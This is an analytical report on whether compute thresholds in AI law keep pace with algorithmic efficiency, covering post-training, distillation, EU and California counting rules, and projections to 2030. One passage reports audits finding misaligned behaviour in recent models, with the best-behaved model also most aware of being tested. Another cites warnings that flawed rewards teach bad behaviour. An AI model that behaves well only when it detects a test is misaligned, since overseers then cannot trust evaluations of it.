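Whether progress appears to have sped up depends on the test. Epoch AI found that the best score on its combined capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, which suggests that efficiency rates estimated from older data are too low. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports no acceleration on one of its four measures, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their recent training on such tasks.

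Loss on unseen text is harder to game. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposed it as a shared measure for AI companies and published OpenAI's own figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a trend to those figures, which OpenAI had measured on its own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

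More compute, better data and better methods all lower the loss, so this does not mean efficiency is improving seven times as fast. Separating their effects requires the compute figure for each model and a scaling curve for the older methods. The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan of Anthropic points out. Still, it is the best public sign that rates estimated from data up to 2025 may be too low for 2026.

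### Why the price of using a model is a different quantity

Headlines about AI becoming ten times cheaper each year usually refer to the price of running a finished model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running benchmarks between April 2024 and October 2025, using a hedonic regression with benchmark score as the only measure of quality. For the best-value models, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

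Part of that price decline came from cheaper chips and part from lower profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models whose weights anyone can download, since many companies compete to host them. After they divided by the improvement in hardware, a decline of about 3× a year remained. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 3.2×, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×. The total price decline ranged from 1.7× a year for the weakest group of models to 31× for the strongest.

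The remaining 3× matches the standard training figure largely by coincidence. Training takes the usual six operations per parameter per token, while running a model takes about two. Suppose one developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, and another trains one with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Both runs take 1.2 × 10^24 operations, so both models fall on the same side of any compute threshold. If they score the same, the second delivers that performance with a fifth of the compute per token, even though it took just as much compute to train.

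Trends in the price of using models can also understate how quickly training compute requirements fall. If developers enlarge models and data in equal proportion, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. A threefold reduction in model size would then correspond to a ninefold reduction in training compute. Estimating the training trend from usage prices therefore requires knowing how developers divided their compute.

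*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar objection to combining three popular figures: the 2024 study's eight-month halving time, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× a year, and the 3× from *The Price of Progress*. The first two are about training models and the third is about using them, and the post attributes the third mostly to distillation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* adds that benchmarks tend to overstate the abilities of distilled models, so part of the price decline may not carry over to real work.

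### The range of annual rates

For a threshold between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, 2×, 6× and 20× a year are reasonable low, central and high rates. The low rate is rounded from the 2.1× that Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments, which leave out post-training and most gains from data. The central rate is the benchmark estimate by Ho and colleagues, which covers recent models and excludes distilled ones. The high rate is Scher's overall expectation for catch-up. The averages near 60× depend too much on a few steep trend lines to use for planning. The older 3× estimate is within the range, but its data end in 2023 and omit post-training.

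| Source | What the rate covers | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | – | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | 1.4× | 2.5× | 8× |
| 2024 study of language models, with updated interval | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 1.5× | 3× | 64× |
| Gundlach | Language models, with data and model size fixed | – | 1.6× | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction from experiments, 2012–2023 | 1.3× (at 10^16 FLOP) | 2.1× (at about 10^22 FLOP) | – |
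| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | – | 3.5× | 4.4× (mathematics) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 2× | 3× | 40× |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models on 38 benchmarks | 1× | 6× | 50× |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all stages of training | 2× | 10× | 50× |
| Scher | Catch-up, including post-training | 2× | 20× | 200× |

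## Gains from post-training, distillation and longer reasoning

A model can become much more capable after pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers, distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and longer reasoning lets a finished model use more computation on each question. These methods can add little or nothing to the number of operations that a law counts.

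### Equal pretraining loss, unequal capability

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%.

OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026. Anthropic published its own in December, along with capability scores for both companies' models. The scores use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The table draws on an account of both disclosures by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

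| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different data, so their losses are not comparable. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their public one. Comparisons between models from the same company are therefore more reliable.

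OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Anthropic's released models gained about that much per year between February 2025 and November 2026. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, a threshold of 10^26 operations covers GPT-4.5 and two other models, but not the higher-scoring o3.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, so both the training and the longer reasoning contributed to o3's lead. The two effects are slightly easier to separate in the Claude figures. Claude 3.6 gained 2.9 points without extended reasoning, and Claude 3.7, which had it, gained another 7.6.

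thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. He also mentions a doubt about the data: OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for that. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 should be safe, since all three came after the change.

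These figures are strong evidence against using pretraining loss or pretraining compute as the only measure of a model. They are weaker evidence against a threshold that also counts reinforcement learning. How much they weaken the case for that kind of threshold depends mainly on how many operations the later training takes.

### What reinforcement learning costs

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Generating a token usually takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 8 × 10^23 operations to generate and learn from a trillion tokens of attempts.

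The compute used for post-training varied widely in 2025. DeepSeek reported a cost of $294,000 for turning V3 into R1. At $2 per chip-hour, that covers 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the time it took to train V3. In July 2025, xAI described the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as running "at pretraining scale". Post-training can therefore no longer be assumed to add only about 1%, which was Heim and Koessler's reason for leaving it out of the compute count.

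For 2026, the only figure is an upper limit. Anthropic says most of its Claude models that year used less than 10^26 operations in total, including reinforcement learning.

Counting operations also understates what developers spend on reinforcement learning. A model generates its attempts one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. A dollar of reinforcement learning therefore buys fewer operations than a dollar of pretraining, so as budgets shift toward reinforcement learning, a compute threshold reflects less of the money spent on a model.

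Developers did not all adopt the method at once. A recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The post suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both speed-ups, but it infers this from their timing and from sparse data. If this is right, developers that have not yet adopted the method could still improve their models faster without larger pretraining runs.

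### What distillation costs

In distillation, most of the released model's ability comes from another model's training run. For example, a developer might train a 400-billion-parameter model (the teacher) on 15 trillion tokens, use it to generate a trillion tokens of text, and then train a 20-billion-parameter model (the student) on that text.

| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3.6 × 10^25 |
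| Generating the text | 8 × 10^23 |
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10^23 |

The last two steps together take about a fortieth as many operations as the first. Generating the text takes several times as much compute as training the student on it, so it matters whether a law counts that step.

Distilling a narrow skill into an existing model can take very little computation. In early 2025, a team led by Niklas Muennighoff fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions, with reasoning generated by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or roughly 10^19 operations, and the result beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. Pretraining the base model had taken several hundred thousand times as much computation. The experiment shows that a developer can bring out a skill with little computation when the base model already has most of the necessary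 knowledge, but it is weak evidence of how much computation a developer would need to add knowledge that the model lacks.

### What longer reasoning costs

A model that reasons for longer generates more tokens before it answers. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to generate 1,000 tokens and about 10^16 to generate 50,000. The extra computation recurs with every question, and the customer usually pays for it.

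The gains can be large but require much more computation. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on its abstract puzzles at two compute settings. The model scored 75.7% at the lower setting and 87.5% at the higher one, which used 172 times as much computation.

No threshold counts this computation, and it would be hard to include. If customers asked for ten million of the long answers a day, the model would pass 10^25 operations in 100 days, although its abilities would not have changed. A developer also can't calculate that total before release. A law could reasonably require developers to test a model with as much reasoning as a well-funded user could buy.

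Developers can also use long reasoning to improve the next model by generating many solutions and training on the best ones. The EU does count this computation, because it is part of making a model.

### Which operations the rules count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed counting rules. Their general principle is that providers should include all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. By the same reasoning, the computation used for failed attempts in reinforcement learning also counts.

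| Operations | EU, toward 10^25 | California SB 53, toward 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned |
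| Training a separate model to score answers | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Answering users after release | Not counted | Not mentioned |

New York's amended RAISE Act drew on SB 53 and probably counts the same stages. Neither state now has a special rule for distilled models.

In the distillation example, the student's EU total is 9.2 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the 10^25 threshold. California clearly counts only the 1.2 × 10^23 spent on training the student. Leaving out the teacher's compute is reasonable, because otherwise every small model distilled from a large one would be assigned the large model's total, however weak the small model was. But the exclusion also lets developers transfer capability to a model below the threshold with little additional compute. The EU's power to designate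 individual models matters most in such cases.

The EU rule is hard to apply for a company that distils from a competitor's model. The company would have to count the operations that model performed to generate the training text, but competitors rarely disclose how large their models are. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, which may not be enough for a guess of this kind. Even with an ordinary estimate of 8 × 10^24, the true total could be just above 10^25 and still fall within that margin.

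The EU also counts compute more narrowly for its lower threshold, the 10^23 figure that indicates a general-purpose model. It includes only operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters, which excludes generating synthetic data.

Under the EU rules, compute used after release still counts toward a model's total, because the Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of pretraining as work on the same model. A provider might use 7 × 10^24 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, and release the model below the threshold. Another 2 × 10^24 a year later would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25, and the provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it would cross the threshold. This may be common. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov judges from the loss figures that both OpenAI and Anthropic probably continue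 pretraining the same base model between releases.

Counting reinforcement learning in full also avoids a bad incentive. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining would push companies toward small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, where a flaw in the rewards can teach bad behaviour. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models found the most misaligned behaviour in the smallest, Haiku 5.5 (a score of 3.19), and the least in the largest, Fable 5.2 (2.67). This evidence is preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

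### When another company modifies the model

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider in its own right if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about what DeepSeek used for the entire main training run of V3.

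The one-third test is too lenient for reinforcement learning. If another company had turned V3 into R1, it would have used about 5% of V3's chip-hours and stayed below a third, even though R1 became one of the best-known reasoning models of 2025. The allowance also grows with the original model. A company that modifies a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations can stay below a third while using almost 2 × 10^25 of its own, nearly twice the amount at which the EU presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. The test is indicative, so the Commission could still treat a smaller modification as significant.

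### Whether large training runs still identify the leaders

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that the shift to inference scaling, or using more computation for each answer, weakens rules based on training compute. A developer can keep a model below the training threshold and make it more capable by using more computation when it runs. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers had assumed AI would become more capable through larger pretraining runs, just as that approach seemed to be reaching its limits and companies were turning to reasoning.

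Pretraining has continued to improve. The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster since early 2026, and the models with the lowest losses are again among the most capable. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, loss fell from 0.279 to 0.237 while the capability score rose from 140.5 to 179.4. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell from 0.904 to 0.761 and the score rose from 127 to 176.4. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have added to the gains from better base models.

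That only partly supports compute thresholds, because better methods also lower the loss, and neither company has published the plot of loss against training compute that Raschka would like to see. Loss is also only loosely linked to capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found no matching acceleration in capability scores when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster.

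Training thresholds are easier to defend when they determine which companies to regulate rather than which models. Distillation needs a teacher model, which someone has to train. OpenAI would have crossed 10^26 FLOPs with GPT-4.5 even if o3 never did, so a rule that places duties on the developer would have covered OpenAI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, still wants a compute threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He would set it at 10^25 for large developers and have regulators also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes his proposal more credible than if it mainly burdened rivals.

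But this defence could weaken too. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations, though it would still need vast computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The EU's compute count leaves out most exploratory experiments. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) finds it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, but still supports limits on pretraining as one measure among several.

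For now, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP that counts reinforcement learning compute is a reasonable way to find the companies that need watching, but it works poorly for deciding which of their models to test. Its main weakness is that it could miss a new company that applies distillation and reinforcement learning to a downloaded base model and so may never need a large training run of its own.

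## Combining the rates into a projection

Suppose algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year and a threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP for three years. Developers could then stay under it while training models that would have needed 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP at the start. A $100 million threshold would erode more, because the same money would also buy more operations each year.

### The erosion equations

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions, first of money into operations and then of operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time. If each improves by a constant factor every year, two numbers are enough to describe the drift:

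- *h* is the yearly growth in the operations a dollar buys, so *h* = 1.4 means 40% more each year.
- *a* is the yearly factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves.

After *t* years:

- A model just under a compute threshold of *T* operations has a capability that needed *T* × *a*^*t* operations in the base year. Reaching the threshold costs 1 / *h*^*t* of what it did.
- If a cost threshold of *D* dollars bought *B* operations in the base year, it now buys *B* × *h*^*t*. A model just under it has a capability that needed *B* × (*h* × *a*)^*t* operations in the base year.
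- To hold capability constant, lawmakers would have to lower the compute threshold to *T* / *a*^*t* or the cost threshold to *D* / (*h* × *a*)^*t*.

If the law raises *D* with inflation, as SB 1047 would have done, *h* should be the inflation-adjusted rate.

The worked example starts from the $2.74 an hour that EconoTimes reported for H100 transactions in October 2026. At that price, 10^26 operations cost $192 million, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, so $100 million buys 5.2 × 10^25 operations. The table uses *h* = 1.4.

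| After three years | *a* = 3 | *a* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability just under 10^26 FLOP, in base-year FLOP | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^28 |
| Compute threshold that holds capability constant | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Capability just under $100 million, in base-year FLOP | 3.9 × 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^28 |
| Cost threshold that holds capability constant | $1.35 million | $170,000 |

The cost threshold starts at about half as many operations as the compute threshold and overtakes it within two years.

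Two older examples give a rough check on the combined rate, *h* × *a*. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8× a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of 3.2× a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 1.3 for *h* and 3 for *a*, for a combined rate of 3.9. Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate for *a* gives a combined rate of 8.4 when *h* is 1.4, much faster than in either example.

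### When the dollar condition starts to decide

In an "and" test such as SB 1047's, the dollar condition takes over from the compute threshold once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million. If they cost *K* today, that happens after

*t* = ln(*K* / *D*) / ln *h*

years. Algorithmic efficiency does not appear in the formula. Starting from $192 million in December 2026, the changeover comes in late 2028 with *h* at 1.4, in mid-2029 at 1.3 and in mid-2028 at 1.5.

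These dates shift easily with the assumed price of compute. In spring 2024, 10^26 operations cost about $165 million on a typical one-year contract, and the formula would have predicted a changeover in November 2025. By October 2025 the cost had fallen to $119 million, slightly more slowly than the formula predicted, but five months later it was back at $165 million. Heim and Koessler priced the same run at only $70 million in 2024, and at that price the dollar condition would have been the deciding one from the first day. They assumed a rent of $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic. Their total also implies that each chip sustains about 700 trillion operations a second, over 70% of an H100's 16-bit peak.

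The wait also depends on when new chips arrive. If rents followed the pattern of 2023 to mid-2024, when chip performance per dollar grew 6% a year, the wait from today would be eleven years. At the doubling rate of the following eighteen months, it would be less than a year.

The dollar condition would also have limited California's ability to respond to better algorithms, since the state agency could adjust only the compute threshold. If the agency had lowered that threshold to hold capability constant, going below 5.2 × 10^25 operations would have had no further effect at today's rental prices, because runs that small cost less than $100 million and are exempt anyway. Lowering the threshold to that point would offset about four months of algorithmic progress at a sixfold annual rate. After the changeover, lowering it would have had no effect.

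### Projection to December 2030

The projection below is an original calculation, not a published forecast. It starts from December 2026, uses the October rent and holds both rates constant for four years. The values of *a* are the low, central and high rates for models near the legal thresholds.

The central *h* of 1.4 has independent support. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year and the cost of training them 3.5× a year, a ratio of about 1.43. The high value of 1.5 matches Epoch AI's series for chips sold since 2023. It also fits a comparison over a longer period, since Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 of 2016, a gain of about 49% a year.

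| | December 2026 | 2030, low | 2030, central | 2030, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rates | – | *h* = 1.3, *a* = 2 | *h* = 1.4, *a* = 6 | *h* = 1.5, *a* = 20 |
| Capability just under 10^26 FLOP, in 2026 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 1.6 × 10^31 |
| Rental cost of 10^26 FLOP | $192 million | $67 million | $50 million | $38 million |
| FLOP that $100 million buys | 5.2 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
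| Capability just under $100 million, in 2026 FLOP | 5.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^29 | 4.2 × 10^31 |
| Compute threshold that holds capability constant | 1.0 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 6.3 × 10^20 |
| Compute threshold that holds its cost constant | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 5.1 × 10^26 |

By 2030 the dollar condition decides in all three cases, so an "and" test gives the same result as the $100 million threshold alone.

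The high column is hard to believe over four years. It implies that a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model of 2026 with 6.3 × 10^20 operations, about a five-hundredth of what GPT-3 took. A single B200 could perform them in eight days. The rate comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, which uses roughly two years of data. That is reasonable evidence for a year or two ahead. Using a catch-up rate to predict new capabilities just under the threshold is far more speculative.

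The central column is also startling, since a thousand B200s could perform 7.7 × 10^22 operations in a day. The projections for the next two or three years are a better guide for lawmakers than those for 2030, because the three cases have had less time to diverge. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, by September 2027 at the high rate, March 2028 at the central rate and April 2030 at the low rate.

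The same trend undermines agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that, to keep catching a given capability, such agreements must monitor more compute over time or a large amount from the start. backslashN raises a related worry about Plan A, a proposal to let developers publish their algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. How long unmonitored clusters stay too small to do so depends mostly on *a*.

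### Which input matters most

The next table, also an original calculation, changes one input at a time from the central case.

| Input changed | Capability just under $100 million in 2030, in 2026 FLOP | Dollar condition starts to decide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 × 10^29 | Late 2028 |
| *a* = 2 | 3.2 × 10^27 | Late 2028 |
| *a* = 20 | 3.2 × 10^31 | Late 2028 |
| *h* = 1.3 | 1.9 × 10^29 | Mid-2029 |
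| *h* = 1.5 | 3.4 × 10^29 | Mid-2028 |
| Advertised rents ($248 million for 10^26 FLOP) | 2.0 × 10^29 | Mid-2029 |
| 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation | 5.2 × 10^29 | Already |
| Cost per operation rises 20% a year | 3.3 × 10^28 | Never |

Algorithmic efficiency has by far the largest effect on capability. Moving *a* from its low to its high value changes the result 10,000-fold, while moving *h* across its range changes it less than twofold. But *a* doesn't affect the cost of reaching a compute threshold or the date when the dollar condition takes over. Those depend on the starting price and the number format at least as much as on the trend in chips. Regulators should therefore study rental prices to learn which small companies a rule will reach, and algorithms to learn how capable the exempt models are.

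The projection assumes that the rates stay constant. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, quoted by IT之家, expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. If *a* started at 6 and rose by half each year, efficiency would improve about 15,000-fold in four years, compared with about 1,300-fold if *a* stayed at 6.

Computation can also get more expensive. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices from 1 October 2026, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. An H100 went from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour and a B200 from $7.15 to $8.50, so each operation cost 17% more on an H100 and 19% more on a B200. A customer who switched from H100s to B200s at the same time still paid about 3% less per operation than before, since 10^26 operations cost $270 million on H100s at the old price and $262 million on B200s at the new one.

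If the price of computation rose 20% in one year and then returned to the central trend, the changeover in an "and" test would be delayed from late 2028 to mid-2030. The increase would do little to stop more capable models from falling below a cost threshold. Capability at a cost threshold keeps rising unless *h* × *a* falls below 1, and with *a* at 6, that would require the price of computation to rise more than sixfold every year.

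**Gains that depend on scale.** The equations apply one value of *a* to runs of every size, although past gains have been greater for large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* presents an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Capability at a fixed amount of compute then rises for a time and stops rising. If that model were right, a fixed compute threshold would eventually stop eroding, but a cost threshold would keep eroding because the same money would buy increasingly large runs.

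In a milder version, three years of progress save a factor of 216 at 10^26 operations, and the saving is proportional to the compute used raised to the power *s*. The threshold that holds capability constant is then *T* / *a*^(*t* / (1 + *s*)). With *s* at 0.2, a value chosen for illustration, the threshold is 1.1 × 10^24 operations, compared with 4.6 × 10^23 when *s* is 0. It falls less because smaller runs benefit less from the new methods.

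Scale dependence may also inflate the estimates of *a*. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the compute budgets of notable models have grown 4.1× a year, which may explain much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms. If frontier runs grow 5× a year and *s* is 0.2, larger runs alone would raise measured efficiency 1.4× a year. If a measured rate of 6 included this effect, the rate at a fixed threshold would be only about 4.3. Capability just under 10^26 FLOP in 2030 would then be about a quarter of the central projection, but still several hundred times today's level.

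Smaller developers may also see slower progress if leading companies keep some advances to themselves. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how smaller developers catch up with the frontier, assumes that everyone benefits from better hardware and algorithms, but it acknowledges this possibility. Withholding advances would lower both *h* and *a* for everyone else, so catching up would take longer, but it would continue as long as developers shared some progress.

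### Why the two aims pull in opposite directions

A legislature might want its compute threshold to keep identifying models of the same capability, or to keep exempting developers with the same budgets. The threshold must fall to *T* / *a*^*t* after *t* years for the first aim and rise to *T* × *h*^*t* for the second, so the ratio between the two grows by a factor of *h* × *a* each year. In the central case, a 10^26 threshold would have to be 4.6 × 10^23 after three years to serve the first aim and 2.7 × 10^26 to serve the second, a gap of almost 600-fold.

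The EU's AI Act directs the Commission to amend the thresholds in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", but doesn't specify whether either should raise or lower them. Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware reflects a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips increase the number of developers who can reach a threshold but don't change the risk from a model at that threshold. Raising the threshold to exempt those developers therefore means accepting more risk. Officials could easily overlook this added risk if they treat the change as a technical update for hardware prices.

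The American dispute over 10^25 FLOP involves both aims. McCandlish says that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that it has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. At the central rate, a tenfold cut offsets about fifteen months of algorithmic progress, roughly the time since California enacted SB 53. The cut would return the threshold to its original capability level, and would need repeating in early 2028.

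Sacks instead wants to keep small start-ups exempt, and objects that the draft federal bill would come to cover them. At the October rental price, 10^25 operations cost about $19 million, and in the central case they will cost $5 million by the end of 2030. Many start-ups could afford that, so he is right that the threshold would reach smaller companies over time. Keeping the cost at $19 million would mean raising the threshold to 3.8 × 10^25 operations by then, when models just under it would be thousands of times more capable than a model trained with 10^25 operations today.

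Lawmakers can cover capable models and spare small developers if they use a separate condition for each aim. A compute threshold can fall with *a* while a test of company size exempts small developers, which is why Anthropic's restriction to large developers matters. The size test has to apply to the company, because a minimum cost for each training run would exempt the cheap, capable models that the lower compute threshold is meant to catch. A company test would still exempt start-ups that train such models, and more start-ups could train them at high values of *a*.

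Heim and Koessler add a reason not to lower the compute threshold automatically at the full rate of algorithmic progress. They treat that rate as an upper limit on how quickly the threshold needs to fall, because the danger from a given capability can also change. For example, if defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks improved, a capability that justified close scrutiny in 2026 might justify less in 2030. The equations hold only capability constant, so whether risk also stays constant has to be judged separately.

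## How many models and developers a fixed line covers

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year, mainly because developers spend more on training and partly because computation gets cheaper. How fast the number rises is harder to establish. In April 2025, two researchers forecast that 24 models would have crossed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, but the public count in May 2026 was three. Many developers no longer publish the figures needed for such a count. Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026 suggests that at least one leading company also used less computation than outsiders had assumed.

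### Followers catch up while leaders move ahead

Cheaper training helps rich and poor developers at the same time. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which a given capability costs less, so more developers can afford it, and a performance effect, in which any given budget, even the largest, buys a more capable model.

They imagine three groups: large investors who try to advance the frontier, secondary actors such as smaller AI companies, and academics or hobbyists with very little money. In the simplest version, each group's budget stays constant, everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and nobody can use a model that someone else trained. The large investors reach each new capability first, and the others reach it later in order of budget, when the large investors already have more advanced capabilities.

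The table illustrates this with invented budgets. It assumes the projection's central rates, with computation getting 1.4× cheaper and methods 6× more efficient each year, and uses the October 2026 rent, at which 10^26 operations cost $192 million.

| Training budget | FLOP it buys today | Matches today's $1 billion model | Crosses 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5.2 × 10^26 | Today | Today |
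| $50 million | 2.6 × 10^25 | After 1.4 years | After 4 years |
| $500,000 | 2.6 × 10^23 | After 3.6 years | After 18 years |

The developer with $50 million matches today's leading model with only about 4 × 10^25 operations, and the threshold will not cover that developer until two and a half years later. The leader's billion dollars still buys twenty times as much effective compute, so it keeps its lead. A fixed compute threshold therefore identifies the leaders reasonably well but covers followers only long after they have acquired the capability that worried the legislature.

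In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval before followers catch up a "critical period". They want leading companies to use it to warn governments about dangerous capabilities and help build defences. For example, a leader could use its better model to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This is a good reason to regulate the leaders most strictly even though the rule misses others, but only where defence is possible. Heim and Pilz think biotechnology may favour the attacker even when the defender has the better model.

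Several of the simplifying assumptions fail in practice. Leaders have widened the gap by increasing their budgets faster than everyone else and keeping some of their methods secret. But a company that releases its model's weights lets followers skip the cost of training. Followers also catch up if a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then better methods have helped only those who had not yet reached that level.

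Some dangerous capabilities may never need a large training run. Pilz and colleagues note that biological tools similar to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, could help someone develop a weapon. Training AlphaFold took only about 10^20 operations, a thousandth of even the EU's 10^23 line, so lowering a general compute threshold is not a practical way to cover such tools.

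### Spending growth matters more than cheaper chips

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues estimated that spending on the largest training runs was growing 2.4× a year, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives the same rate. The more recent estimate for frontier language models is 3.5× a year. Total compute budgets have grown at similar rates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports growth of 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, although those budgets also cover serving customers.

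Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Spending has grown 3.5× a year, which accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth in compute on a log scale.

A developer whose biggest run takes 10^24 operations would need almost fourteen years of price declines to reach the 10^26 line on a constant budget, but less than four years if its budget also grew 2.4× a year. A regulator who tracked only the price of computation would therefore miss most of the reason coverage expands.

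*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that the cost of the largest training runs grew about 2.3× a year, doubling every ten months, while the cost of training to any given capability fell by a factor of about four a year, or a thousandfold in five years. It therefore projected that only a few developers would remain at the frontier, but that capabilities would spread rapidly to others. Even developers cut off from better chips by export controls would trail the frontier by only two to three years, provided they could still use new algorithms.

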